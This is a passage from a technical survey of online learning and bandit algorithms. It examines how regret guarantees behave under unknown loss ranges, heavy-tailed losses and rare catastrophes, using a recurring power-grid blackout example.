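If every error at one company blacks out a country and every error at another causes a loss of 1, a scale-free algorithm makes exactly the same choices for both, because it can treat a loss as large only relative to other losses it has seen. This matters more for catastrophes than for ordinary losses. Although the property is desirable in an algorithm that should work in any unit, it is odd in one that is supposed to be careful.

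### Shrinking large losses, and skipping them

A more general device turns almost any algorithm that needs a known range into one that doesn't, as long as the learner's set of choices is bounded. It comes from Cutkosky (2019), in *Artificial Constraints and Lipschitz Hints for Unconstrained Online Learning*. He starts from an easier game in which the learner receives a "hint" before each round, a number that the coming loss will not exceed. Existing proofs go through almost unchanged in that game. Real learners get no hints, so Cutkosky makes them up:

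1. Use the largest loss seen so far as the hint for the next round.
2. If the new loss exceeds the hint, shrink it to the size of the hint before passing it to the algorithm.
3. Raise the hint to the true size of the loss.

The algorithm never receives a loss above its hint, so its guarantee holds for the losses it receives. The regret on the real losses also depends on how much the shrinking removes. If the record rises from 1 to 10, then to 1,000 and then to 1,000,000, the shrinking removes 9, 990 and 999,000. These sum to 999,999, the last record minus the first. The intermediate records cancel however many there are, so in the expert game the shrinking adds at most one maximal loss to the regret.

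Suppose that no loss exceeds 1 for 999 rounds, and that in round 1,000 the model the learner follows causes a blackout while another model has no loss. The learner's loss is 1,000,000, but the algorithm updates on a loss of 1. If the algorithm inside is Hedge, its own regret bound for 1,000 rounds is about 34. Adding the 999,999 left out of the update gives a correct bound of about 1,000,033 for the learner. Hedge's learning rate for such a run is about 0.14, so the update reduces the weight of the model that caused the blackout by 13%, the same as for an ordinary error.

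This approach is hard to fault by the standard of regret. In the worst case, a single dangerous day at the end adds about $M/2$ to any algorithm's regret, so an extra term of $M$ is within a factor of two of the best possible. But hardly anyone would want a grid operator to learn from blackouts this way, because the algorithm would receive the full loss only from a second blackout of the same size.

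The technique has still become a standard tool. *Fully Unconstrained Online Learning* (2024) clips each gradient to a running hint in this way. *Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization* (2025) first assumes correct hints, then replaces them with the largest gradient so far. *High-Probability Minimax Adaptive Estimation in Besov Spaces via Online-to-Batch* (2026) feeds clipped gradients to a separate one-dimensional algorithm for each coordinate to handle unbounded noise.

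Orseau and Hutter's algorithm skips the update when a loss is too large compared with the accumulated cost of earlier rounds. It treats the loss as zero but still lowers the learning rate, so that it doesn't keep skipping. Each skipped loss is at least as large as all previously skipped losses combined, so together they add up to at most twice the last one. Skipping helps on unbounded sets, where SOLO FTRL's bound contains the largest loss times $\sqrt T$. Orseau and Hutter's bound instead contains the last skipped loss times $\sqrt\tau$, where $\tau$ is the round in which that loss occurred.

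This is a clear improvement if large losses come early. Orseau and Hutter argue that they usually do, for instance in gradient descent, where the largest losses tend to occur in the first few steps. They describe the most likely bad case as a long run of tiny losses with a large one at the very end, which is the pattern a rare catastrophe produces. After 999 losses of 1, the algorithm skips any loss of at least $\sqrt{999}$, or about 32. The loss from a blackout is well above that, so the algorithm skips it and does not penalize the model that caused the blackout.

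### Bandits have to keep looking

A bandit learner sees only the losses of the arms it plays, so it also has to discover the range by playing. Hadiji and Stoltz (2020), in *Adaptation to the Range in K-Armed Bandits*, study arms with random rewards from a bounded range that the learner doesn't know. Their algorithm combines AdaHedge with extra exploration, and in one setting its regret is at most about

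$$M\left(10.1\sqrt{KT\ln K}+10K\ln K\right).$$

This bound matches the one EXP3 achieves with a known range, except that its constants are larger. For ten arms and 10,000 rounds, it is about $5{,}063M$, compared with $679M$ for EXP3 and $10{,}000M$ for the worst possible learner.

That bound has to hold for the hardest bandit problem at each $T$. On one fixed problem, an algorithm that knows the range, such as UCB1, can have regret that grows only like $\ln T$. Hadiji and Stoltz prove that a learner who doesn't know the range cannot achieve both guarantees. If its worst-case regret grows like $\Phi(T)$, its regret on a fixed problem with at least one inferior arm grows at least like $T/\Phi(T)$. A worst-case rate of $\sqrt T$ therefore means a rate of at least $\sqrt T$ on fixed problems too, and a rate of $T^{1/4}$ on fixed problems requires a worst-case rate of at least $T^{3/4}$. Their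 algorithm has a parameter that lets the user choose any point along this trade-off.

In the proof, one arm has a mean reward 0.5 below the best arm's. If that arm also gave a reward 1,000 above its usual mean once in every 1,000 plays, on average, its true mean would be 0.5 above the previous best arm's. A learner that knows rewards never exceed 1 can rule this out. Without that knowledge, it has to play the arm roughly 1,000 times before it can be reasonably sure that no such reward exists, and over a longer run it has to consider even rarer and larger rewards.

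So a bandit learner that does not know the range spends more time on arms that look bad. The rare event in this argument is an enormous gain, but a learner that tries those arms to find it also incurs any rare losses they have.

### When the learner's choices have no limit either

An expert's probability cannot exceed 1, but a coefficient in a linear model can be any size, and a large coefficient magnifies the next loss. The learner now faces two unknowns, the size $G$ of the largest gradient and the size $\|u\|$ of the comparator. *Scale-free Unconstrained Online Learning for Curved Losses* (Mayo, Hadiji and van Erven, 2022) reports that a learner who knows $G$ can achieve regret of order $\|u\|G\sqrt T$, up to a logarithmic factor, without knowing $\|u\|$. A learner who knows only an upper limit $U$ on $\|u\|$ can achieve regret of order $UG\sqrt T$.

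A learner may suffer much higher regret if it knows neither a bound on the gradients nor a bound on the comparator's norm, $\|u\|$. Cutkosky describes a lower bound that he and Kwabena Boahen proved in 2017 for algorithms whose regret bound is roughly proportional to $\|u\|$. Depending on how fast the gradients grow, such an algorithm may incur extra regret as large as $e^T/T$ over $T$ rounds.

Exponentials come from compounding, as the betting strategy in Cutkosky's own algorithm shows. The learner treats its past gains as wealth and bets a fraction of it each round, which can increase the wealth by up to half. After 50 favourable rounds, the wealth may have grown by a factor of 640 million, and the stakes with it. The learner's stakes may therefore be enormous when a gradient larger than all previous ones arrives.

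The exponential penalty disappears if the learner receives a correct hint before each round about how large that round's loss can be. *Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization* lists several papers that recover the usual rate under this condition, including one by Andrew Jacobsen and Cutkosky from 2022. The condition is weaker than knowing $M$, since the learner only needs a limit for the next round. A grid operator with a good weather forecast might be able to supply one each evening for the next day. But a wrong hint on the day of the blackout is no better than a wrong $M$.

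Without hints, Cutkosky limits the size of the learner's choice to $\sqrt T$. This works well against comparators within the same limit. If the comparator is larger, $T$ is less than $\|u\|^2$, so even a learner that loses $\|u\|G$ more than the comparator in every round has a regret of at most about $\|u\|GT\le G\|u\|^3$. The limit therefore replaces the exponential penalty with a cubic one that doesn't grow with $T$. For 10,000 rounds and a comparator of size 10, the cubic penalty is as large as the main term $\|u\|G\sqrt T$, and it exceeds the main term for larger comparators.

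Mayo and colleagues report a matching lower bound, which shows that the cubic term is unavoidable in general. They also show that it isn't needed for the logarithmic loss or the squared error in ordinary prediction problems, where the learner sees the relevant data before it predicts. For linear regression with squared error, their bound is proportional to $Y^2\ln T$ for large $T$, where $Y$ is the largest value the learner has had to predict. This bound grows very slowly with $T$, but if consumption on one day is 1,000 times its usual level, the factor $Y^2$ rises a million-fold.

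### The guarantee on the first day

Suppose the company uses the daily learning rate of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, and for 10,000 days the losses of its models never differ by more than 1. By then its regret bound is 319 ordinary losses. On day 10,001 some of the models cause a blackout, and the bound rises to 18 million.

Both figures are correct, because each covers the losses up to its own date. But the company could not have calculated even the 319 on the first day, and when it could, the figure contained no information about the next morning. A company that knew $M$ from the start would have had a bound of 107 million on the first day, which is a very weak guarantee but sets a limit in advance. Adaptive algorithms can run without knowing $M$, and their regret stays in proportion to the worst loss that has occurred. The company still has to find out from engineers how large that loss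 can be.

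## What can be guaranteed when losses are random and heavy-tailed?

Engineers who cannot say how bad the worst blackout would be may still know roughly how rare the bad ones are. If losses are random, this can be enough for a regret bound that the company can calculate on the first day. The usual way to express such knowledge is the finite-moment condition from the first section. Most work on heavy tails assumes a bound $u$ on the moment of order $\alpha$ of a random loss $X$,

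$$\mathbb{E}\left[|X|^{\alpha}\right]\le u$$

for some $\alpha$ above 1 and at most 2. At $\alpha=2$, the variance is finite. The condition forces large losses to be rare, because a loss of $x$ or more can have a probability of at most $u/x^\alpha$. With $u=1$ and $\alpha=2$, a loss of 1,000,000 can occur at most once in a trillion days on average. With $\alpha=1.1$, it can occur once in four million days, or about every 11,000 years.

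Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012), in *Bandits with heavy tail*, worked out what a bandit learner can achieve under this condition. Each arm has a fixed distribution, and regret is the sum, over all rounds, of the difference between the best arm's mean and the mean of the arm played. They write about rewards, but the condition is the same for losses.

### Why the ordinary average fails

A learner such as UCB1 needs an estimate of each arm's mean and a margin of error around it. The natural estimate is the average of past observations. If $n$ is the number of observations, $v$ bounds the moment of order $\alpha$ around the mean and $\delta$ is the probability of error that the learner tolerates, Bubeck and colleagues' margin for the average is

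$$\left(\frac{3v}{\delta\,n^{\alpha-1}}\right)^{1/\alpha},\qquad\text{while better estimators achieve}\qquad v^{1/\alpha}\left(\frac{c\,\ln(1/\delta)}{n}\right)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}$$

for some constant $c$. Both margins shrink at the same rate as $n$ grows. They differ in $\delta$, which has to be tiny because the margins must hold over the whole run. Bubeck and colleagues set it to $t^{-2}$ in round $t$, or one in a trillion in the millionth round. For an arm with variance 1 and 10,000 plays, the average then needs a margin of about 17,000, and the best of their alternatives needs 0.105.

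The average is usually far more accurate than that, but its rare errors are large. For example, an arm that pays 20,000 with probability one in 400 million, and otherwise nothing, has a mean of 0.00005 and a second moment of 1. In 10,000 plays, the large payment has a 1 in 40,000 chance of occurring, and the average then jumps to 2. If the payments had a normal distribution with the same variance, the chance that the average was off by even 1 would be below $e^{-5000}$. Bubeck and colleagues use examples of this form to show that the large margin comes from the average itself and not from a weakness in their proof.

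### Three robust estimators

The truncated mean replaces very large observations with zero before averaging. Observation number $t$ counts only if its size is at most

$$B_t=\left(\frac{u\,t}{\ln(1/\delta)}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

With $u=1$, $\alpha=2$ and $\delta$ at one in a trillion, the threshold $B$ is about 19 for the 10,000th observation and 190 for the millionth. The moment condition limits the error from truncation, since losses above $B$ contribute at most $u/B^{\alpha-1}$ to the mean. The remaining observations are bounded, so standard concentration inequalities apply to them. The threshold rises with $t$ to balance the truncation error against the sampling error. Because truncation is centred on zero, adding the same constant to every reward can change which arm the learner prefers.

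The median of means avoids this problem:

1. Divide the observations into about $8\ln(1/\delta)$ blocks of equal size.
2. Take the ordinary average of each block.
3. Use the median of these averages as the estimate.

For 10,000 observations and the same $\delta$, there are 222 blocks of 45. Each block's average is reasonably accurate with probability at least 3/4, and the median can be far off only if at least half of the block averages are. The probability of that shrinks exponentially as the number of blocks grows. The estimate can be calculated without knowing $\alpha$ or $u$, but the margin around it depends on both.

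Olivier Catoni's estimator reduces the influence of large observations gradually. The ordinary average is the number $m$ for which the deviations $X_i-m$ sum to zero. Catoni multiplies each deviation by a small constant and applies a function that is almost linear near zero but grows only logarithmically further out, then finds the $m$ for which the results sum to zero. With 10,000 observations, variance 1 and an estimate near zero, a loss of 1,000,000 counts about as much as 290 losses of 1. This estimator has the best constants of the three, but it requires a finite variance with a known bound, and the learner has to store every observation.

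### The cost of heavier tails

Bubeck and colleagues put these estimators and their margins into a version of UCB. When the variance is finite, its regret is of the same order as for bounded rewards, which they call "remarkable". For smaller $\alpha$ the worst-case regret is of order

$$u^{1/\alpha}\,K^{1-1/\alpha}\,T^{1/\alpha},$$

up to a logarithmic factor, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on the powers of $K$ and $T$.

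For a million rounds, the factor $T^{1/\alpha}$ is 1,000 at $\alpha=2$, 10,000 at $\alpha=1.5$ and about 285,000 at $\alpha=1.1$. All three grow more slowly than $T$, but at $\alpha=1.1$ the average per round is still about 0.285. Reducing that average to 0.01 would take $10^{22}$ rounds, compared with 10,000 at $\alpha=2$.

On a fixed bandit problem, the regret grows only like $\ln T$ for every $\alpha$ above 1, but the factor multiplying the logarithm can be very large when $\alpha$ is close to 1. For an arm whose mean is $\Delta$ below the best, that factor is proportional to $(1/\Delta)^{1/(\alpha-1)}$. For $\Delta=0.1$, this is 10 at $\alpha=2$ and 10 billion at $\alpha=1.1$. The example behind the lower bound shows why the factor is so large at $\alpha=1.1$. One arm gives a reward of about 9.8 million roughly once in 49 million plays, and the other gives the same reward half as often,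 so their means are 0.2 and 0.1. A learner that plays a million rounds has at most a 2% chance of seeing even one reward, so it usually has almost no evidence about which arm is better.

### Distributions that change over time

A power grid's loss distribution changes over 27 years. *Adaptive Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Heavy-Tailed Multi-Armed Bandits* (Huang, Dai and Huang, 2022) allows for such changes by letting an opponent choose, before the game starts, a different distribution for every arm in every round. Each distribution must satisfy the moment condition with $u=\sigma^\alpha$. This restores some of the generality that regret theory gives up when it assumes random losses, though the opponent still cannot choose losses without regard to their moments.

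Their algorithm, HTINF, belongs to the same family as SOLO FTRL from the previous section but uses EXP3's loss estimates. These estimates magnify losses on rarely played arms, so HTINF ignores any loss above a threshold that is lower for arms it is less likely to play. The threshold is proportional to $\sigma\,(t\,x)^{1/\alpha}$, where $x$ is the probability of the arm it played. With $\sigma=1$ and $\alpha=2$, the threshold in round 10,000 is about 15 for an arm with probability 1/2 and about 2 for an arm with probability 1/100.

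HTINF matches the rate $\sigma K^{1-1/\alpha}T^{1/\alpha}$ without the extra logarithm. The proof needs an assumption that Huang and colleagues call truncated non-negativity. For some optimal arm, and for every threshold $B\ge0$, the losses beyond the threshold must not average out to a gain:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[X\cdot\mathbf 1\{|X|>B\}\right]\ge 0.$$

Under this assumption, ignoring large observations can only make the optimal arm look better than it is, so the learner never rejects that arm because it ignored a gain. The assumption holds automatically if losses are never negative, as when a company counts only damage.

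HTINF needs $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ as inputs. A second algorithm in the same paper, AdaTINF, achieves the same worst-case rate without either. *uniINF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) adds a guarantee that regret grows only logarithmically when the distributions happen to stay fixed, again without requiring the moments as inputs. When a loss is large, its algorithm counts the loss as zero in estimating the arm's quality, but uses a clipped version of it to slow down learning.

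As Chen and colleagues report, Cheng, Zhou and Ji showed in 2024 that truncated non-negativity is unnecessary if the learner knows $\alpha$ and $\sigma$. A learner that doesn't know them needs some further assumption instead, and Chen and colleagues list finding a weaker one as an open problem.

### The price of not knowing the moments

The moments depend on rare events, so they are hard to estimate from limited data. In the blackout example, the company would have to know how bad blackouts can be and how often they happen, which is close to what it wanted to find out.

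*(ϵ, u)-Adaptive Regret Minimization in Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (Genalti, Marsigli and colleagues, 2023) proves that a bandit learner cannot in general match the known-moment regret rate without knowing the moment bound $u$ or the moment order $\alpha$. For any algorithm, any two possible moment bounds $u$ and $u' > u$, and a long enough run, there is a bandit problem satisfying one of these bounds on which the algorithm's regret exceeds the known-moment rate by a factor of order $(u'/u)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha^2}$. At $\alpha=2$, if $u'$ is a trillion times $u$, this factor is about 1,000, ignoring constants. Since $u'/u$ can be arbitrarily large, no fixed factor is enough. Not knowing $\alpha$ also increases regret, by a factor that in the paper's result grows at least like $T^{1/16}$, which is only about 2.4 for a million rounds.

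The reason is similar to the one for an unknown loss range. Without a moment bound, the learner has to keep playing an arm that looks bad in case it has a rare, enormous reward.

Genalti and Metelli (2026), in *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits*, work out the best rate possible without extra assumptions. The table gives the resulting power of $T$ for a million rounds, leaving out constants, logarithms and the dependence on $K$ and $u$.

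| Moment order $\alpha$ | $\alpha$ and $u$ known | Only $\alpha$ known | Neither known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1.5 | 10,000 | 32,000 | 46,000 |
| 1.1 | 285,000 | 316,000 | 433,000 |

Not knowing $u$ increases regret by the largest factor when the variance is finite, where the rate rises from $T^{1/2}$ to $T^{2/3}$. Hadiji and Stoltz showed that a learner keeps the rate $T^{1/2}$ when rewards are bounded but their range is unknown, so an unknown moment is harder to handle than an unknown range. The last column gives the best possible rates for an algorithm that also keeps the rate $T^{2/3}$ at $\alpha=2$. For every fixed $\alpha$ above 1, average regret still goes to zero as $T$ grows. But for any given number of rounds, some $\alpha$ close enough to 1 makes the regret proportional to $T$, so a learner that knows nothing about $\alpha$ has no useful guarantee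 for a run of fixed length.

A crude algorithm achieves these rates. It plays all arms in turn for a while, compares their medians of means, and then plays the winner until the end, whatever losses follow. With ten arms and a million rounds, the trial phase takes about 25,000 rounds, or 2,504 per arm. If one arm causes a disaster once in 10,000 plays, there is a 78% chance that none occurs during its trial, and a single one would barely change the median of means anyway. If the algorithm chooses this arm, it keeps playing it through roughly a hundred disasters.

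Genalti and colleagues recover the known-moment rate by assuming truncated non-negativity, which they state for rewards, with the sign reversed. They also show that the assumption doesn't make the problem easier for a learner that knows the moments, so it substitutes for that knowledge. Their algorithm, AdaR-UCB, plays each chosen arm twice and keeps the results in two lists. It uses the first list to find a truncation threshold and the second to estimate the mean with that threshold.

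The bound's constants are large. For ten arms, a million rounds and $u=1$, its main term is about 527,000 at $\alpha=2$ and about 20 million at $\alpha=1.1$. Regret cannot exceed 2 million, because every mean lies between −1 and 1, so the bound is vacuous at $\alpha=1.1$ even though it has the best possible rate.

### When the learner sees every loss

The impossibility results don't apply to learners that see the consequences of choices they did not make. In online convex optimisation, some old algorithms even work without any truncation. Let the learner choose points from a set of diameter $D$, and let each round's gradient $g_t$ be random, with the correct average and $\mathbb{E}[\|g_t\|^\alpha]\le\sigma^\alpha$. The scale-free algorithms of the previous section have a regret of at most a constant times $\sqrt{\sum_t\|g_t\|^2}$ on such a set, for any sequence of gradients. For $\alpha$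 between 1 and 2,

$$\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|g_t\|^2}\;\le\;\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|g_t\|^{\alpha}\right)^{1/\alpha},$$

and the average of the right-hand side is at most $\sigma T^{1/\alpha}$. The algorithm does not need to know $\alpha$ or $\sigma$ for this.

Ordinary online gradient descent achieves the same rate with the right step size $\eta$. In the standard proof, each round adds at most $\eta\|g_t\|^2/2$ to the regret, and this bound has an infinite average when the variance is infinite. But the learner cannot move further than $D$ in one step, so the amount added is also at most $D\|g_t\|$. Together, the two limits bound it by a multiple of $\|g_t\|^\alpha$, and with $\eta=D/(\sigma T^{1/\alpha})$ the expected regret is at most $1.5\,D\sigma T^{1/\alpha}$. The argument fails on unbounded sets because it relies on the edge of the set to limit the effect of huge gradients, as truncation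 would. A huge gradient can still displace the learner for many rounds. With $\alpha=2$, $\sigma=1$ and a million rounds, a gradient of 1,000,000 moves the learner to the edge of the set in one step, and ordinary gradients of size 1 may need about a thousand rounds to bring it back.

In the experts setting, this result is weaker than it looks, because the relevant size of $g_t$ is the largest loss among all $N$ experts on that day. Even if each expert's losses have a small second moment, the largest of the $N$ losses can have a second moment $N$ times as big. To show how much this matters, Moulin and colleagues use losses made up of an ordinary part between 0 and 1 and a shock of size $\sqrt n$, up or down, which occurs with probability $1/n$. They set $n=NT$, so about one shock occurs in the whole game.

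With 10,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, $n$ is 100 million and a shock has size 10,000. The second moment $\theta$ of every loss is at most 4, and the main term of the usual regret bounds is

$$\sqrt{\theta\,T\ln N}=\sqrt{4\times10{,}000\times\ln 10{,}000}\approx607.$$

But the bounds for algorithms that adapt to an unknown range, including AdaHedge, also have a "lower-order" term that depends on the largest loss. There is a 63% chance of at least one shock among the 100 million losses, so the expected largest loss is at least 5,000, which makes this term more than eight times the main one.

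A large bound does not prove that the regret is large. The shock nearly always hits an expert that the learner isn't following, since the learner meets one in only about 1 in 10,000 games. Moulin and colleagues doubt that a better analysis could give the existing algorithms a much smaller bound, but their support for this is a sketched argument and some experiments, not a proof.

They remove the largest-loss term by giving every expert its own learning rate. Write $r_t(i)$ for the gap between the learner's loss and expert $i$'s loss on day $t$. The learning rate $\eta_{t,i}$ falls as the squares of these gaps add up, and the algorithm makes no update for an expert on a day when $|r_t(i)|$ exceeds $1/\eta_{t,i}$. When this happens, $\eta_{t,i}|r_t(i)|$ is above 1, so

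$$|r_t(i)|\;\le\;\eta_{t,i}\,r_t(i)^2.$$

The regret bound already includes the right-hand side for every round, so skipping the update adds no new kind of term, and the largest loss never appears by itself. Earlier techniques that shrank or skipped large losses used one threshold for all experts, which brought the largest loss across all experts into the bound.

Moulin and colleagues give two algorithms of this type. The first has regret of order $\sqrt{\theta T\ln N}$. The second has $\ln(NT)$ in place of $\ln N$, but its regret grows only logarithmically with $T$ if one expert is consistently better on average. Both work without knowing $\theta$ but need a finite second moment, though Moulin and colleagues expect extending them to smaller $\alpha$ to be fairly straightforward.

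They also treat the squared error, which brings the result close to the original electricity problem. Suppose forecasts never exceed $Y$, while actual consumption is random and has no ceiling, but its second moment is at most $s$. The regret is then of order $(Y^2+s)\ln(NT)$. A standard bound for this problem instead contains the largest squared error, which can be of order $T$ under the same condition.

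### How rare a disaster can be before the bound is useless

Back at the company with ten models and 10,000 days, let each model cause a blackout worth $M$ with probability $p$ per day, and ignore ordinary errors. The second moment is $pM^2$, and the expert bound becomes

$$\sqrt{pM^2\,T\ln N}=M\sqrt{pT\ln N},$$

leaving out constants. For one blackout in a thousand days, this allows 4.8 extra blackouts over the run, a large improvement on 107. But the company would expect only ten blackouts in total if it picked a model blindly. If blackouts happen once in 10,000 days, the bound allows 1.5 and blind choice leads to one.

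The bound improves on blind choice only when $pT$ exceeds $\ln N$, that is, when each model is expected to cause more than 2.3 blackouts. This threshold does not depend on the size of the blackout. A moment condition helps with disasters that repeat often enough for the learner to compare the models' records, but it gives no useful guarantee against a disaster that is likely to happen once or not at all.

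Comparing means also requires that they be finite. *Breaking the Moments Condition Barrier* (2021) deals with rewards without a finite mean and notes that the truncated mean and the median of means no longer work for them. It proposes a "mean of medians", which averages the medians of many small groups.

When the medians of small groups are averaged, the error shrinks faster than Bubeck and colleagues' lower bound allows for all distributions with the same moments, so the method must also rely on some other feature of the distributions' shape. If a loss is usually zero and very rarely enormous, the median of a small group is nearly always zero, and so is the average of such medians.

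### What truncation throws away

A learner that estimates mean losses correctly can still be led to risk a catastrophic loss. Suppose one arm loses 1 every round, while another has a one-in-a-million chance each round of losing 900,000 and otherwise loses nothing. The second arm has the lower expected loss, 0.9 a round, so a learner that always plays it has zero expected regret. Over a million rounds, that learner has a 63% chance of losing 900,000 at least once.

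Truncation also delays the learner's reaction to the catastrophes that do occur. If an arm loses $M$ with probability $p$ and otherwise nothing, the smallest valid moment bound is $u=pM^\alpha$, and the threshold of the truncated mean becomes

$$B_t=M\left(\frac{p\,t}{\ln(1/\delta)}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

A catastrophe counts only if $B_t$ is at least $M$, which requires $pt\ge\ln(1/\delta)$. With $\delta$ at one in a trillion, the learner ignores every catastrophe until it has played the arm often enough to expect about 28 of them. This number doesn't depend on $M$ or $\alpha$. A larger, more cautious $u$ reduces it, but only by raising the threshold for all losses.

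The other methods behave similarly. With 222 blocks, the median of means stays at an ordinary value as long as fewer than half of the blocks contain a catastrophe. AdaR-UCB sets its threshold from the data, and after a million rounds it can discard up to about 229 of the observations in the list that determines the threshold. If an arm has caused fewer catastrophes than that and its other losses are ordinary, the threshold settles below all the catastrophic losses.

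The expert algorithm with the $\ln(NT)$ bound reacts sooner, because it also updates the models that did not cause the blackout. Suppose that only one of the company's ten models ever causes blackouts, that it is initially followed with a probability of 10%, that all blackouts are equally bad, and that there are no ordinary errors. The first blackout doesn't change the probabilities. For roughly the first dozen blackouts, the algorithm skips the update for the model that caused them. But the gap $|r_t(i)|$ is much smaller for the other nine models, so the algorithm raises their probabilities from the second blackout onwards. This lowers the tenth model's probability, to about 7.7% after the second blackout.

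This is consistent with the proofs, because the moment condition guarantees that the ignored losses contribute little to the mean compared with the margin of error, and regret depends only on means. But the bandit algorithms based on UCB use that margin optimistically, treating an uncertain arm as if it were as good as the data allow. A safety engineer would want to assume the arm is as bad as the data allow, and would probably investigate after the first blackout.

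## What can be guaranteed when gains are capped and losses are not?

Running a power line close to its limit saves the electricity company a little fuel, and very occasionally it may take down the grid. Suppose that each day the company either does this or leaves the line alone. If acting well gains 1, a catastrophe costs $M$ and $p$ is the probability of a catastrophe, then acting gains $(1-p)-pM$ on average. It beats doing nothing only if

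$$p<\frac{1}{1+M}.$$

For a blackout that costs 1,000,000, the threshold is about one in a million.

Showing that an action is this safe takes a great deal of evidence. The chance that $n$ independent trials all go well is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-pn}$, which falls to 5% when $pn$ is about 3. After $n$ trials without a failure, the company can therefore say with 95% confidence that $p$ is below $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that $p$ is below one in a million, the company needs about three million trials without a blackout, which would take about 8,200 years at one a day.

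The trials are also dangerous. If $p$ is exactly at the threshold, three million trials cause three blackouts on average. If $p$ is a tenth of the threshold, they still have a 26% chance of causing at least one. After one blackout, the company needs about 4.7 million trials in total to reach the same confidence.

### Apple tasting

If the company leaves the line alone, it doesn't find out what would have happened. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long named this kind of one-sided feedback in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*. A learner sees a sequence of apples and either tastes or discards each one. Tasting a rotten apple is a mistake, and so is discarding a good one, but the learner never finds out whether a discarded apple was good. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a spam filter, whose users rarely check the messages it filtered out.

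When some rule from a known collection labels every apple correctly, the lowest achievable expected number of mistakes stays constant, grows like $\sqrt T$ or grows like $T$, depending on the collection. The $\sqrt T$ case doesn't arise for a learner that sees every label.

Two of their examples show how lopsided the problem is. If exactly one kind of apple is rotten, the learner can taste everything until it finds that kind, and it makes at most one mistake. If exactly one kind is good, it has to keep tasting apples that are probably rotten. Over 10,000 rounds it can taste one in 100 of the unknown apples, which leads to at most about 100 rotten apples tasted and 100 good ones discarded, on average. (Randomness is not essential. Chase and Mehalel (2025), in *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, give the first widely applicable learner that does without it.)

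These results count both kinds of mistake equally. If rotten apples are poisonous, the first example is no longer easy, because the learner's one mistake is a poisoning. In the second, let a poisoning be a loss of $M$ and a discarded good apple a loss of 1. A learner that tastes unknown apples with probability $q$ has an expected loss of up to $qTM+1/q$. This bound is smallest when $q=1/\sqrt{TM}$, where it equals $2\sqrt{TM}$. Discarding everything gives a loss of at most $T$, so tasting at this rate has the better guarantee only when $T$ exceeds $4M$, which is four million rounds for $M=1{,}000{,}000$. Over $4M$ rounds, the learner may still poison itself twice on average.

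### Heaven or Hell

No learner can avoid this difficulty without further assumptions. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate it with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the learner cannot tell which is which. If a coin flip decides, every learner has a one-half chance of ending up in Hell. If the rewards differ by 1 per round, expected regret over $T$ rounds is $T/2$.

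*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that such traps rule out sublinear regret even if the learner knows its environment is one of finitely many possibilities. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) presents negative results for a more general class of environments and argues that progress in AI won't remove the problem.

Plaut and colleagues sort the usual approaches by their assumptions. Some researchers assume that every error is recoverable, and others give the learner prior knowledge, such as a list of forbidden actions or a safe policy. A third group provides a mentor. A less obvious approach is to compare the learner only with the best behaviour from its current state onwards. Under this comparison, a learner in Hell has no further regret, because all actions there are equally bad.

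Liaw and Plaut work without a mentor and let the learner abstain. Abstaining would not be enough if Heaven's reward were unlimited, because the learner could miss an unlimited gain. They therefore cap gains at 1, so a learner that abstains misses out on at most 1 per round.

### Commit or abstain

In this model, the learner already has a policy that works well in familiar conditions, such as an automatic controller for the grid. In each round it sees an input $x_t$, a list of $n$ numbers that might describe the weather and the demand for power. If it commits, it follows the policy and receives a reward $r(x_t)$ plus random noise, where $r(x_t)$ is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. If it abstains, it receives 0 and doesn't learn what committing would have brought. Regret is measured against a comparator that knows $r$ and makes the better choice for every input.

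The origin stands for the most familiar situation, in which committing has a positive reward, and the distance $\|x\|$ from the origin measures how unfamiliar an input is. Liaw and Plaut also assume that the reward is $L$-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most $L$ times the distance between two inputs. Since $r(0)>0$, it follows that

$$r(x)>-L\|x\|.$$

Losses have no overall ceiling, but they are bounded at any given distance from the origin. With $L=1$, a loss of 1,000,000 can occur only 1,000,000 or more units from the origin.

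Their first theorem concerns learners that always commit in the first round, much as UCB1 starts by playing every arm once. Suppose the inputs come independently from a distribution whose average distance from the origin is infinite, and let $r(x)=1-L\|x\|$. No round has negative regret, so the first round alone gives

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\left[0-(1-L\|x_1\|)\right]=L\,\mathbb{E}\|x_1\|-1=\infty.$$

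The Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, has this property. In its standard form, half of all inputs lie within a distance of 1 from the center, and only about one in 1.6 million lies more than 1,000,000 away. With $L=1$, the first commitment therefore does no harm in half of all runs, but in rare runs the harm is so large that the average harm is infinite. Abstaining for the first ten rounds and then committing regardless of the input would not help.

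The second theorem shows that caution has limits too. Suppose every input lies at distance $T$, and a coin flip decides between two reward functions, $r^+(x)=1$ and $r^-(x)=1-L\|x\|$. The learner gets no information about the coin until it commits, so the probability $q$ that it ever commits is the same in both cases. If it does commit and the function is $r^-$, it loses at least $LT-1$. If it never commits and the function is $r^+$, it misses a gain of $T$. Its expected regret is therefore at least

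$$q\,\frac{LT-1}{2}+(1-q)\,\frac T2,$$

which grows in proportion to $T$ whatever $q$ is. (The last step of the published proof multiplies by the smaller of $q$ and $1-q$, which is zero for a learner that never commits. The weighted average above avoids this problem.)

The inputs in this example move further away as the run gets longer. For any fixed distribution, sublinear regret is possible.

### The algorithm

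Liaw and Plaut's algorithm commits only within a trusted ball around the origin, whose radius is $\ln T$:

1. Divide the space of inputs into cubes, or bins, with sides of length $w=T^{-1/(n+2)}$, and keep those that touch the trusted ball.
2. If an input falls outside these bins, abstain.
3. Otherwise, take the average reward seen so far in that bin, add a margin for random error and add $L\sqrt n\,w$, the most that the reward can vary within a bin.
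4. If the total is negative, abstain in this bin for the rest of the run. If not, commit and update the average.

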